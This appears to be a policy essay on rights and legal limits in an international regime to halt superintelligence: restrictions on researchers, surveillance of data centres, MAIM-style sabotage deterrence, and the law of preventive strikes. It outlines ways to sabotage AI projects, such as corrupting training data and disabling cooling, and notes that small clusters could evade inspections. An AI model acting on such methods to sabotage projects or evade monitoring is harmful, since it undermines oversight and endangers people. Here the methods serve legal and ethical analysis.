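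The ban lapsed after the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and returned in March 2026, once UN sanctions were back in force. Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Sanctieregeling Iran 2012* (2026) still applies to everyone, but its fourteen fields include "advanced physics" and "advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences". Officials may use names and birthplaces, which can reveal ethnicity, to judge whether an applicant has a network in Iran. Applicants cover their passport photos to limit this. The text no longer mentions nationality, but officials could easily end up using it in these judgments, since almost anyone who grew up in Iran knows people there. They should not count a brother who runs a bakery in Shiraz as a network, though they probably should count an old supervisor at a weapons laboratory.

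### Killing scientists

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers in Tehran killed four Iranian scientists with bombs and guns. Most observers blame Israel for these killings and for Fakhrizadeh's in 2020, though Israel has not formally accepted responsibility. In June 2025, on the first night of its twelve-day war with Iran, Israel openly bombed the homes of several nuclear scientists. Its ambassador to France later said it had killed at least 14 scientists during the war. Relatives and neighbours died too. According to Iranian state media, one strike killed the 17-year-old son of the scientist Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber, and another killed Sedighi Saber himself days later.

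In 2007 the Security Council named Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoon Abbasi, both later killed, on a list of people whose assets states should freeze. Abbasi survived a bomb in 2010 and died in the strikes of 2025. Intelligence services surely knew of both men anyway, so the list may have made no difference. But an AI regime that tracked the few hundred people who matter most to the field would draw up a similar list, and under the MIRI draft the American and Chinese governments would receive all of it.

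Outside war, human rights law permits a state to kill someone only as a last resort against an immediate threat to life. A scientist driving to work almost never poses such a threat. In war, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, designing weapons is normally too indirect to count, because other people still have to build and fire them. Some of the experts the committee consulted doubted that this would hold in extreme cases, such as that of the scientists who worked on the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Scientists who are also members of the armed forces have less protection, and Iran's critics say that some of the scientists killed were members.

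The ethical debate is about when a person is liable to attack, meaning that she has lost her right not to be attacked and attacking her does not wrong her. The political theorist Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), allows attacks on munitions workers in their factories, since they make what soldiers need to fight, but not in their homes. By that standard, the strikes on sleeping scientists were wrong even if their work made them targets during the day. Jeff McMahan, in *Killing in War* (2009), bases liability on moral responsibility for a threat of unjust harm. On his account, a scientist who knowingly builds a bomb for an aggressive government can be more liable than a frightened conscript. Attackers must still have no less harmful way to stop the threat. The scientist may also be much less responsible if the government forced him to work or if he sincerely believed the bomb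 would only deter an attack.

McMahan's view fits many people's intuitions about willing servants of terrible regimes. But each government decides for itself whose cause is unjust, so Iran could use the same argument to justify killing Israeli or American weapons designers. This is a strong reason to keep the legal protection of scientists even if some of them are morally liable to be killed.

The case for holding AI researchers liable is weaker than the case for holding bomb designers liable. Someone who publishes a cheaper training method may want to improve medical software, and the method becomes dangerous only if other people use it to build something far more powerful. Experts also disagree about how dangerous superintelligence would be, so a researcher can honestly believe the fears are exaggerated. The hardest case is the head of a secret project who knows the warnings, accepts the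 risk for everyone and is about to start the decisive training run. Even then, her colleagues could probably continue without her, and cutting power to the machines would stop the run more reliably than acting against her.

Killing a scientist to stop knowledge from spreading is even harder to justify than killing her to stop a project. She would keep her knowledge after leaving the project, so she could never be safe from a regime that treated that knowledge as the threat. Such killings may also fail. David Lammy, then Britain's foreign secretary, told Parliament during the 2025 war that strikes could not destroy the knowledge Iran had gathered over decades.

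### What a fair restriction would need

A regime that restricts scientists should first define which subjects it restricts. The Dutch list of 2013 let a student check whether her course was on it, while a term like "advanced physics" would leave her unsure. The MIRI draft falls somewhere between. Its four categories are fairly specific, but the division that applies them could also change them. The categories include work that would undermine the regime's monitoring. A computer scientist who found that small clusters could evade the inspectors could report this to the authorities but perhaps not to the public, and outsiders would have to trust the regime's claim that its inspections worked.

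The regime should also judge applicants individually. It can require everyone who wants to work on a listed subject to ask permission, but it should base any refusal on something about the applicant, such as an undisclosed job at a weapons laboratory. Suspicion can be badly wrong. In 2015, US federal agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, at gunpoint for allegedly sending China the design of a restricted device. The government dropped the charges four months later, after other physicists explained that the drawings showed something else.

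An appeal should go to someone who did not make the decision. The Dutch system had such appeals from at least 2010. Under the MIRI draft, researchers may ask the division to clarify or change its categories, but Articles VIII and IX give them no appeal if it refuses. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches, and the same judge could hear researchers' complaints. Criminal cases need ordinary trials, with no punishment for work that was legal when the researcher did it. The ban on retroactive punishment matters because the draft provides for interviewing people about careers that were lawful at the time.

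Finally, scientists who lose their work for everyone's safety should be compensated. American law already lets inventors claim compensation when the government keeps their patents secret. Scher and colleagues mention the Moscow centre as a model for keeping AI experts in peaceful work. Paying all 5,000 researchers at the top companies an illustrative $500,000 a year each would cost $2.5 billion a year, a small fraction of what those companies spend on data centres. The jobs would have to be voluntary, because assigning researchers to them would come close to forced occupation.

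Failing to compensate people is unfair but usually doesn't fall below the human-rights floor. Imprisoning researchers without an independent hearing does if the regime persists, and so does helping a government that imprisons them this way, for example by giving it interview records. Trying a researcher for a crime against humanity would at least give her a lawyer and a chance to answer the charge. But the United States and China, the two governments running the regime, don't belong to the International Criminal Court, so they might help send other countries' scientists to a court whose authority they reject over their own.

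### Can narrow rules contain ideas?

Defenders of broad rules can point to the transformer, the design that cut computing needs about sevenfold. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published it in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages. A committee looking for work on superintelligence would very likely have let the paper through. Scher concedes that the later effects of research are hard to predict, and that the secrets behind AI progress are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect. A short list of forbidden topics would miss a similar idea if it appeared in a paper on translation or protein folding.

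This argument supports reviewing a lot of research but gives little reason to punish many researchers. A regime could require everyone in machine learning to submit papers before publication and let them publish if they hear nothing within, say, 30 days. Software could clear most papers within hours. This would be a real limit on freedom of expression, but a tolerable one if the danger is anything like what MIRI's researchers fear. Prison could remain for people who knowingly break a specific, written rule. Review can cover many people because it burdens each of them only slightly, whereas a travel ban or a criminal charge needs evidence about the person it targets.

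The rules also don't have to stop every leak while chips remain scarce. An idea is much less dangerous if nobody can secretly gather enough chips to use it, so secrecy only needs to delay its spread. Harsher measures against scientists add little to that delay. The US government's lawsuit against *The Progressive* failed to keep the magazine's hydrogen bomb article out of print, and imprisoning the author would not have made the information secret again.

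The argument weakens if better methods keep reducing the number of chips that a dangerous project needs. Once an idea and a home computer are enough, restricting a short list of subjects or people will no longer work. Restricting tens of thousands of specialists now would be much better than monitoring every household's computer later. But the same reasoning would support a new restriction each time an old one failed, so a regime would have to decide in advance what it will not do to scientists, even if a dangerous idea spreads.

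If AI systems take over much of this research, the regime could closely monitor them instead of people, which Scher notes raises fewer legal and moral objections. A rule that stopped commercial models from helping with banned research would affect far more researchers than police could interview, without jailing anyone. But someone would still have to check what users ask those models to do, which could mean monitoring many people who have nothing to do with AI research.

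## Who answers when governments violate rights to enforce the agreement?

Under the draft agreement by MIRI's researchers, national governments would do most of the enforcement. Their police would find hidden chips, their courts would punish banned research, and their spies would look for secret projects. Some of these police forces already torture people, and some of the courts convict people in a few minutes. If they use the same methods to enforce the agreement, their own governments are to blame, but the regime may share responsibility.

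### Ordering, helping, tolerating, coexisting

Suppose police in a member state arrest an engineer for hiding 40 AI chips in a warehouse and hold her for a year without trial.

If the council had ordered members to lock up chip smugglers without trial, the regime would clearly be responsible. Under the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations, with commentaries* (2011), an organisation is responsible if it gets around its own obligations by binding its members to do what it could not lawfully do itself. This holds even if the act is lawful for the member, so the council couldn't avoid responsibility by assigning the detentions to a government that has signed fewer treaties.

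More often, a regime would help without giving orders, for example by training the police unit or passing on the engineer's address. Under Article 14, an organisation that aids a state in a wrongful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful for the organisation. Lawyers disagree about whether it must also intend to assist the wrongful act. The articles are not a treaty, and many international organisations objected to parts of them. An organisation's responsibility also depends on its own legal obligations, and international organisations rarely join human rights treaties. An AI coalition might therefore be bound only by customary law, such as the bans on torture and slavery, unless its founders wrote more into the agreement.

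The UN's own rule is stricter in one respect, because it applies even when the UN's help didn't cause the violations. In 2009, UN peacekeepers in Congo were supporting army units that killed civilians, and UN lawyers advised that this support had to stop if the abuses went on after the mission had protested. A general rule followed in 2011, set out in the United Nations' *Human rights due diligence policy* (2013). UN bodies must assess the record of any foreign police force, border guard or intelligence service before they train, fund or equip it. If the force commits grave violations, they must protest, and if the violations continue, they must suspend support. A UN body that taught the police to count chips would have to stop if the same unit routinely tortured burglars. But "grave" means abuse on a significant scale, so detaining one engineer would probably not be enough.

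A regime might also learn of her detention and keep accepting the unit's reports. The Commission's articles may not cover this, because an organisation answers for inaction only if it had a duty to act. Morally, the regime is in a worse position than a bystander, because its rule led to the arrest and it benefits from the work of the people who made the arrest. If it knows about the detention and could refuse the unit's evidence, it is open to moral criticism for continuing to accept it.

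If the police who enforce the agreement also jail poets for reasons unrelated to chips, that abuse doesn't count against the regime, just as it doesn't count against the Universal Postal Union, which helps deliver the country's mail.

### Drug control and the gallows

The closest precedent is international drug control. The UN's 1988 convention against drug trafficking, which nearly every state has joined, requires members to criminalize trafficking and to punish it according to its gravity, for example with prison. It doesn't require execution, but it allows harsher measures than those it lists. Harm Reduction International's *The Death Penalty for Drug Offences* counts 36 countries that keep the death penalty for drug crimes. Amnesty International's *UN drug control bodies must take urgent action* (2026) puts drug executions in 2025 at 1,257, or 46% of all known executions.

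Most of these executions took place in Iran, where the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) has worked since 1999. *Aiding Executions* (Provost, Snip and Bychawski 2026), published with Harm Reduction International, which campaigns against the executions, traces the funding. Between 2005 and 2010, Britain, France, Italy, Germany and others funded a UNODC programme that advised Iran on a new drug law, including how to classify drugs. An evaluation suggests that UNODC hoped this would lead to milder sentences. In 2011 Iran instead extended the death penalty to more drugs, including methamphetamine. UNODC's next programme supplied 28 sniffer dogs, which Iranian officials credited with helping them seize more than 42 tons of narcotics.

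In a position paper, UNODC (2012) set out how it might respond when a partner violates rights. It could fund a safeguard alongside the risky work, such as public defenders alongside prosecutors. It could also seek written promises, complain to ministers, freeze support and, as a last resort, withdraw it. UNODC warned that even training border guards might make it responsible if the people they arrested were later sentenced to death. If executions continued after it had protested, it "may have no choice" but to freeze or withdraw support.

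UNODC stayed in Iran. Fedotov (2014), then its head, replied to critics that the office advocated abolishing the death penalty and that he had raised the matter with governments in private. An outside evaluation that year called human rights the most critical issue for the Iran programme. Paul Janssen, who led the evaluation, told Provost and colleagues that the head of UNODC's Iran office had all but forbidden him to mention the subject.

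Denmark stopped paying in 2013, and Britain and Ireland also withdrew their funding. In 2017 Iran sharply raised the quantities of drugs required for a death sentence. By 2020 it was executing about 25 people a year for drug offences, but in 2025 it executed at least 955. Parvin Mousavi, who was hanged between those years, had been paid about €15 to carry what she thought was medicine, according to a source who spoke to the group Iran Human Rights. UNODC's current Iran programme has a budget of $22 million, almost $9 million more than the previous one. Japan, which doesn't execute people for drug crimes, has paid for port scanners, drug detectors and dogs.

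UNODC's *Response to requests for comments* (2026) argues against withdrawing from any country. Drug markets cross borders, it says, so excluding any country would create gaps that increase the risks for everyone. UNODC also says that it follows the UN's due diligence policy and that donors earmark more than 99% of its income for particular activities.

The argument about gaps has some force, and the people running an AI regime would make it too. Provost and colleagues also say only that the devices could be used in arrests that end in execution, and don't show that they were. But the UN policy doesn't require that link. UNODC's 2012 paper allowed the agency to withdraw only the support that aids a violation and continue the rest. It could have kept supporting Iran's methadone clinics, which it had helped to establish, without giving dogs to the police.

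It is also unclear whether staying in Iran gave UNODC much influence, since executions reached record levels after it had been there for more than 20 years. The evidence that leaving worked is mixed too. Iran was also under domestic pressure to reform, the reform didn't last, and Japan and Russia kept supporting Iran's drug police. But leaving did end the Danish government's part in the executions, which a duty to respect rights requires even if the executions continue.

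Due diligence seems to fail most easily when the people who apply it also want the programme to continue. A UNODC planning document for Indonesia classed human rights violations by its partners as a "reputational risk" of low likelihood and low impact. In 2025 evaluators found that staff in the region often treated due diligence as a formality. The same year, UNODC's head in Indonesia congratulated the country's drug agency on seizing almost two tonnes of methamphetamine from a ship. Prosecutors asked for the death penalty for all six crew members. One of them, Fandi Ramadhan, was a 24-year-old who had just joined the ship, and judges sentenced him to five years in prison.

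Like the drug treaties, the MIRI draft sets no maximum penalty. Members would have to punish banned AI research with penalties that are proportionate and severe enough to deter, and Scher and colleagues mention punishments for treason as a precedent. The United States and China both keep the death penalty, so an explicit ban on executing anyone for breaking the agreement would not be redundant. The two governments would also fund the technical body's regular budget, so its staff would depend on the governments they might need to criticise.

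### What the inspectors could read

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy. Courts and UN experts usually judge surveillance by tests much like those for restricting the right to science: a clear, public law must authorize it (legality), no less intrusive method would do the job (necessity), and the intrusion must not be excessive for the good it does (proportionality). If the aim is to prevent human extinction, almost any loss of privacy looks proportionate, so the necessity test has to be the main limit on surveillance.

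Much of the monitoring in Article VII of the MIRI draft would meet a human-rights floor. Inspectors who count chips, cameras pointed at server racks, and meters for power and heat reveal little about anyone except the technicians. Training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so a data centre with slower cables could run models that answer people's questions but could not train on a large scale. Nobody would have to read the data it processes.

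Other methods go further by having operators declare what their chips had been doing and letting inspectors rerun some of the work to check the results. To rerun a chatbot's work, inspectors would need the questions people had asked it, which might include a patient's symptoms or a lawyer's notes on a client. But they would need very few of these questions. If 1% of declared jobs were false, checking 500 at random would catch at least one false declaration more than 99% of the time, even in a data centre that had run ten million jobs. Software inside the data centre could compare the results and report only whether they matched. Reading every conversation would therefore fail the necessity test.

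For supervised training runs, operators would have to give the technical body access to all code and training data. If a hospital trained a model on its records, foreign inspectors could see those records. The draft requires supervised access and logs, and bars inspectors from taking data away, which is a reasonable start. Legality is a bigger problem, because the technical body would choose and update the verification methods. People can't know when someone may read their messages if the rule is in a technical protocol they never see.

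The pressure to read users' messages would also grow if governments waited until AI systems could do dangerous research themselves. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it was enough to watch training, because existing models were too weak to do much of that research. With more capable systems, the regime would also have to control how people use them, which the researchers expect to require more invasive measures. AI companies already check some users' requests for signs of bioweapons work, for example. The danger to rights would increase greatly if the results went to police who treat criticism of the government as a crime.

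### Spying on outsiders, protecting informants

Article X encourages but does not require members to look for dangerous AI projects in countries outside the agreement. They would use "national technical means", which in the draft include satellites, intercepted communications and cyber operations. Searching a whole country's messages for mentions of chips would invade many people's privacy, while a satellite image of an unusually hot building would invade hardly anyone's.

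The draft would require members to act consistently with generally recognised principles of international law, but this protects outsiders less than it seems to. The United States has long argued that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights doesn't bind it outside its own territory, and China never ratified it. European courts have set higher standards. In 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court held that the country's foreign intelligence service must respect the privacy of foreigners abroad. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights accepted bulk interception only with independent authorisation beforehand and independent review afterwards. The draft provides neither safeguard for an engineer in Nairobi whose messages the coalition intercepts.

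Members would also promise not to hide things deliberately from each other's technical means. Arms control treaties used similar wording to stop governments from hiding missiles from satellites. Because the AI draft counts intercepted communications among those means, a government might argue that encrypted messaging is concealment and ban it. The drafters probably didn't intend this and could easily rule it out.

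Informants could make some of this spying unnecessary, because someone who works in a secret data centre knows things that satellites can't show. Scher and colleagues note that nuclear safeguards don't protect informants from their own governments, and the draft is meant to protect them better. It forbids retaliation against whistleblowers and their relatives, from dismissal to imprisonment, and cancels any contract that would silence them. Whistleblowers may report anonymously, and members must offer them safe travel as well as asylum.

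Two other parts of the article weaken this protection. The technical body must keep informants' identities secret except when disclosure is strictly necessary, but it must also share everything with Washington and Beijing, with no exception for informants. If a Chinese technician reported a hidden Chinese cluster under her own name, her government could receive the report. The protection covers people who reveal breaches of the agreement or risks of extinction, so an inspector who discovered that police were using the monitoring data to find dissidents might not qualify, although the regime would need to hear from him to stop violating rights.

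### When one of the leaders jails its critics

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse centralised data centres, monitored training and the tracking of researchers, though they expect worse from the current race. They suggest narrow powers, shared control between countries and transparency as safeguards, and point out that the US government already carries out extensive surveillance. Even if they are right about the race, that doesn't justify every way of enforcing a halt, and existing surveillance offers little reassurance.

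In *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, Risse describes how Chinese authorities in Xinjiang monitored the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, with facial recognition, compulsory phone software and risk scores that could trigger detention. He argues that regulation increases repression when a government has strong powers over AI but no commitment to rights. He also finds serious failings in the United States, so the question concerns both leading AI powers.

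One answer is that a regime that includes rights-violating governments can still meet the human-rights floor. The floor applies to what the regime does, and much of what its members do is separate from it. The Soviet Union helped write the Non-Proliferation Treaty and invaded Czechoslovakia weeks after signing it, yet few people think this made nuclear inspections illegitimate. A halt would also need China's participation to work, and if it failed, Uyghurs would be exposed to the same catastrophe as everyone else. Counts of the chips in data centres would also be of little use to secret police.

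The opposing argument is that China would help run this regime, whereas Iran is only one of the countries where UNODC works. The Chinese agencies that watch dissidents could also look for illegal chips. Through the technical body, they could receive intercepted messages, interview records and job histories from other members and use them against an exile's relatives. The UN's own standard would then require the technical body to protest and suspend its support, but Beijing could veto the suspension. Because the body could not stop helping without the abuser's consent, it would likely continue to take part in the violation.

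The second answer fits the MIRI draft better, because the draft shares everything with both governments and lets no one else stop it. The first would fit a regime that handled only chip counts, power readings and the results of automated checks, and whose staff could withhold anything that identified a person. The nuclear precedent supports this distinction, because Moscow sat on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency but had no veto there.

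## When may states sabotage or attack an AI project to stop it?

When sanctions fail to stop an AI project, other states must either accept it or stop it themselves by hacking its computers, cutting its power or bombing the building. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want rival powers to deter each other by threatening such sabotage. The draft agreement by MIRI's researchers would let members carry it out as a last resort.

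### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone. A state with sole access to it might design weapons that nobody else could match, including defences that could stop nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that promises wouldn't help, since Russia would hardly trust an American assurance of peaceful use. If AI systems took over AI research entirely, which they call an intelligence recursion, a small lead could quickly become unbeatable or the developer could lose control of the result, and either outcome would threaten the rivals' survival.

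The rivals would also have the means to act. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres too large and hot to bury easily, and most AI companies guard their secrets badly. A worried state would start with espionage. If that confirmed its fears, it could move to covert sabotage, such as paying an employee to spoil a training run, then to open cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, and finally to missile strikes. The proposal's name, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), echoes the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

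Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on stopping the project first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to show why the difference matters. Suppose a nuclear first strike costs *I*, has a probability *π* of disarming the enemy, and brings damage *D* in retaliation if it fails. The strike is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. With invented values of 10 for *I* and 1,000 for *D*, victory must be worth about 120 if *π* is 0.9, but 9,100 if *π* is 0.1. Missile submarines keep *π* low, so each side can safely wait. In an AI race, waiting is dangerous because the winner would dominate the loser in every field, so nobody can threaten a second strike. Sabotage would give the side that is behind another way to protect itself.

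Left alone, this could produce panicky attacks, so the plan includes measures to prevent them. States would tell each other which activities would provoke sabotage, with an intelligence recursion as the main example, and would agree on a ladder of responses so that a small attack serves as a warning. They would build data centres far from cities but avoid hardening them drastically, because a state that can't hack a rival's project may bomb it. Delaney concludes from this, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, that supporters of MAIM should oppose the strictest level of cybersecurity. That conflicts with the other half of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's strategy, which asks companies to keep model weights away from terrorists.

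### What the critics doubt

Delaney splits the case for MAIM into three claims, using China and the United States as an example: China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, it would then attack American AI projects hard enough to delay them by at least six months, and the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. He gives these claims probabilities of 70%, 60% and 60%, which multiply to about a 25% chance that MAIM works as its supporters describe.

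Some of the doubt is about whether states can judge a rival's progress. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are poor signs of progress, because a new algorithm can matter more and satellites can't detect it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised American officials in January 2025 for roughly this reason. A state could also overestimate a rival's progress. If China bought huge numbers of chips for a national cloud service, Washington might take this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. Because each side would know that the other might panic, both would have a reason to attack first.

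Red lines are another weakness. AI coding agents already do much of the engineering at AI companies, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out, so the shift to fully autonomous research will probably be gradual. A leader could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. David Abecassis, who helped write the MIRI draft, thinks the final stage could take only days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Three researchers at RAND, an American research institute, doubt that the threat would deter at all. A state that stops voluntarily loses its programme, which is about what it would lose to sabotage, so it may as well carry on.

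Hendrycks and Khoja replied to these critics in September 2025. They say that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years. They also say red lines needn't be precise, since nobody has tested exactly how destructive a cyberattack on America would have to be to bring a nuclear response. In their view, even a government determined to race would have to spend money protecting its data centres, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

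The reply is convincing about the dangers of racing but weaker on how sabotage would communicate a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja say that early attacks can warn a rival that it has crossed a line, and that MAIM doesn't require the victim to know who attacked. But engineers who blame a spoiled training run on a software fault have received no warning, and a government that blames the wrong country may retaliate against it.

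It is uncertain whether leaders would go as far as using missiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless activity, but notes that Washington risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. According to RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, an attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting benefit from being first. MAIM depends on leaders holding these beliefs.

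Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, urges American officials to rehearse how they might keep China from reaching artificial general intelligence (roughly human-level AI) and at what point they would step in. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reported this as a call to consider bombing data centres, and Stokes does include strikes among the options. But he also argues that such AI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, which removes much of the reason for an attack.

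### How much time would an attack buy?

A published model of such attacks estimates that destroying chips would delay either superpower by roughly one to five years. It uses forecasts of each country's computing power, which put China at about 9% of the world's total at the time of the attack, and accounts for how more chips speed up the search for better methods. In the model, destroying even 90% of a country's existing chips has little effect, because the new chips arriving each year soon outnumber the old ones.

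Bombing the few factories that make advanced chips delays the rival nearly ten times as long. But it works best early, when there is least evidence of danger, and is much less effective once the rival has installed the chips it needs. Destroying factories and data centres together, then 90% of new chips every month, causes the longest delay and amounts to a long war. No attack in the last year before superintelligence delays the rival by more than three years.

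The government under attack could also seize 90% of the surviving chips and give them to its leading laboratory. In the model, this nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centres and factories. After a lighter attack, the leading project could end up with more computing power than before. Attacking would be harder for China, because it would have to hit more sites with forces that can't easily reach them, and because it depends on smuggled and imported chips from the same factories.

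The model assumes that the victim will do whatever it takes to keep racing, which may be too pessimistic. It also concerns superpowers. If a regime controlled the chip supply, a small country with one large data centre and no chip industry could not replace what it lost, so a single strike might stop its project for many years. Strikes to enforce a worldwide halt on such a country therefore seem more likely to work than American strikes on China.

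The value of delaying a project also depends on how people use the time. Two extra years could save many lives if researchers used them to learn how to control superintelligence. If the rival instead moved its project into a mountain and dropped its safety testing to catch up, the attack could make a catastrophe more likely.

### Article XII of the MIRI draft

Under Article XII, a member may take "protective actions" without the council's permission. It needs credible evidence that a state or group, inside or outside the agreement, is carrying out activities aimed at superintelligence in breach of the rules, or "imminently intends" to do so. The member may then sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or attack its hardware. The article sets conditions:

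- The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort.
- Except in emergencies, milder measures come first, such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.
- The attacker may not use the action to annex territory, change a government or take resources.
- As soon as security permits, it must publish a statement giving its purpose, the activities and assets it is targeting and the conditions for stopping.
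- It must stop once the coalition certifies that the activity has ended, the target gives up its chips, or the attacker itself decides that the threat has passed.

Other members promise not to retaliate or treat the action as a provocation. The Executive Council, meaning the United States and China, then reviews the action and can impose restrictions on a member that acted wrongly. Scher and colleagues say most treaties leave such threats unspoken, but they spell theirs out because clear consequences deter better and only written rules can limit abuse. They also give a member accused of a violation five days to explain itself, in the hope that others will wait for a ruling before attacking.

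These are real restraints, more definite than anything in MAIM. But the emergency exception may apply to nearly every case, since speed is what makes superintelligence frightening. The public statement need not include evidence, so people in the target country would be told the reason for the bombing but couldn't check whether it was true. Washington or Beijing could also block any finding against itself, as they can in other disputes.

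The trigger is also too broad. Training a model as large as GPT-4 would break the agreement, and an attacker could cite the size of the run as proof that the project was "aimed at" superintelligence, though hardly anyone thinks GPT-4 was about to become one. A safer rule would require separate evidence of that aim, such as plans for much larger runs or for AI systems to design their successors.

### What the law permits

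Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen list three exceptions: the consent of the affected state, authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack. Article 51, the Charter's provision on self-defence, mentions only an attack that "occurs", and lawyers have long argued over whether a state may act sooner.

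Those who argue that a state may attack an AI project to stop it usually cite the *Caroline*, a steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. In 1837 British troops crossed into the United States and burned it, and an American died. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A training run that will last months leaves plenty of time to deliberate. Corn and Jensen conclude that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack.

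Article XII still appeals to self-defence, but the draft requires an imminent forbidden activity rather than an imminent attack. Its defenders could point to a looser reading of the law by Britain's attorney general, who said in 2017 that governments should also consider how grave the threat is and whether they will have another chance to stop it. That reading would help a state that learned of a rival's secret plan to use superintelligence as a weapon. It hardly fits a government that sincerely wants to cure diseases and is about to lose control of its system, because that government isn't planning to attack anyone.

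Consent is a better basis for using force against members, who would have signed Article XII, though the draft would also allow attacks on states that have left. Outsiders have not consented, and a treaty between other states can't take away their protection under the Charter. But the Security Council could authorise force against them. With the United States and China already in agreement, a resolution would need seven more votes and no veto from Russia, France or Britain, so a coalition would have little excuse for not seeking one.

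Sabotage by computer is less clear, and an opinion article in The National (2026) calls it a legal grey area. The Australian Army Research Centre says that legality generally depends on the nature and extent of the effects. Applied to the ladder, this gives roughly the following:

| Step | Example | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Copying a laboratory's research plans | International law has no general ban |
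| Spoiling data | Slipping false material into a training set | Usually below force, but unlawful if it coerces a government over its own affairs |
| Destructive cyberattack | Disabling the cooling so that chips burn out | Probably force if the damage is serious |
| Military strike | Hitting the building with missiles | Force, and unlawful unless an exception applies |

Corn and Jensen think that carefully designed sabotage could slow China's AI without breaking any rule. They focus on the intended outcome, so sabotage meant to dictate another state's choices may be illegal coercion. That is a problem for MAIM, which aims to make rivals change their AI policy. Spoiling a dataset might be lawful if done quietly but not if done as a signal.

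### Osirak, Stuxnet and Fordow

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. Israel argued that it had to act then because the reactor would soon start operating, and bombing it after that would spread radiation. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. Iraq then greatly expanded its nuclear programme in secret. The political scientist Dan Reiter cites growth from 400 scientists to 7,000. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied the programme from Iraqi sources, concluded that the raid set off a secret weapons programme, though it also forced Iraq onto a slower technical path.

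Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly 1,000 of the 9,000 or so centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz in Iran in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them within about a year. The worm killed nobody, and neither government has admitted to it. In 2013 a group of international lawyers agreed that it was a use of force, but according to Corn and Jensen no state has said so.

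In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and nine days later the United States joined in, partly to disable the enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. The day before Israel attacked, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency had found Iran in breach of its obligations. But American intelligence had said in March that Iran was not building a bomb, and American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet two days after the first attack. The war killed more than 1,000 people in Iran and about 30 in Israel. According to an early American intelligence assessment, the attacks delayed Iran's programme by a few months. The Pentagon later said the delay was up to two years. Inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. By March 2026 Iran and the United States were fighting again.

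All three attacks delayed the programme, but none ended it. Syria is a better precedent, because it never rebuilt the suspected reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the 2025 strikes and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, which was meant to reduce Iraq's ability to make weapons of mass destruction. Iraq's stocks of such weapons were already gone, so that operation is at least as much a warning about acting on suspicion as it is a precedent.

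### Is it just to strike first?

Michael Walzer separates pre-emptive war, against an imminent attack, from preventive war, against a danger that may develop later. In *Just and Unjust Wars* he rejects wars to preserve the balance of power. He allows a state to strike first if its enemy clearly intends to injure it and is actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger. A rival's growing lead in AI does not by itself meet this test.

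Loss of control fits the test badly, because a superintelligence could kill everyone even if nobody intended to hurt anyone. But people require imminence mainly because distant threats are uncertain and leave time for other remedies. Those reasons would be much weaker if investigators had the plans for a decisive training run, most independent experts agreed that nobody could control the result, and every milder measure had failed. A cyberattack to disable the machines could then be just even though no armed attack was coming. Experts currently disagree deeply about the danger, so the condition of expert agreement is hard to meet.

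Proportionality alone would permit too much. If a strike carried a 1% risk of a nuclear war that killed a billion people, it would kill ten million people in expectation. Cutting the chance of human extinction by an eighth of a percentage point would save the same number. Nobody can estimate the effect of a strike that precisely, so an official who wanted to attack could always choose numbers that justified it. As with surveillance, necessity has to be the stricter test.

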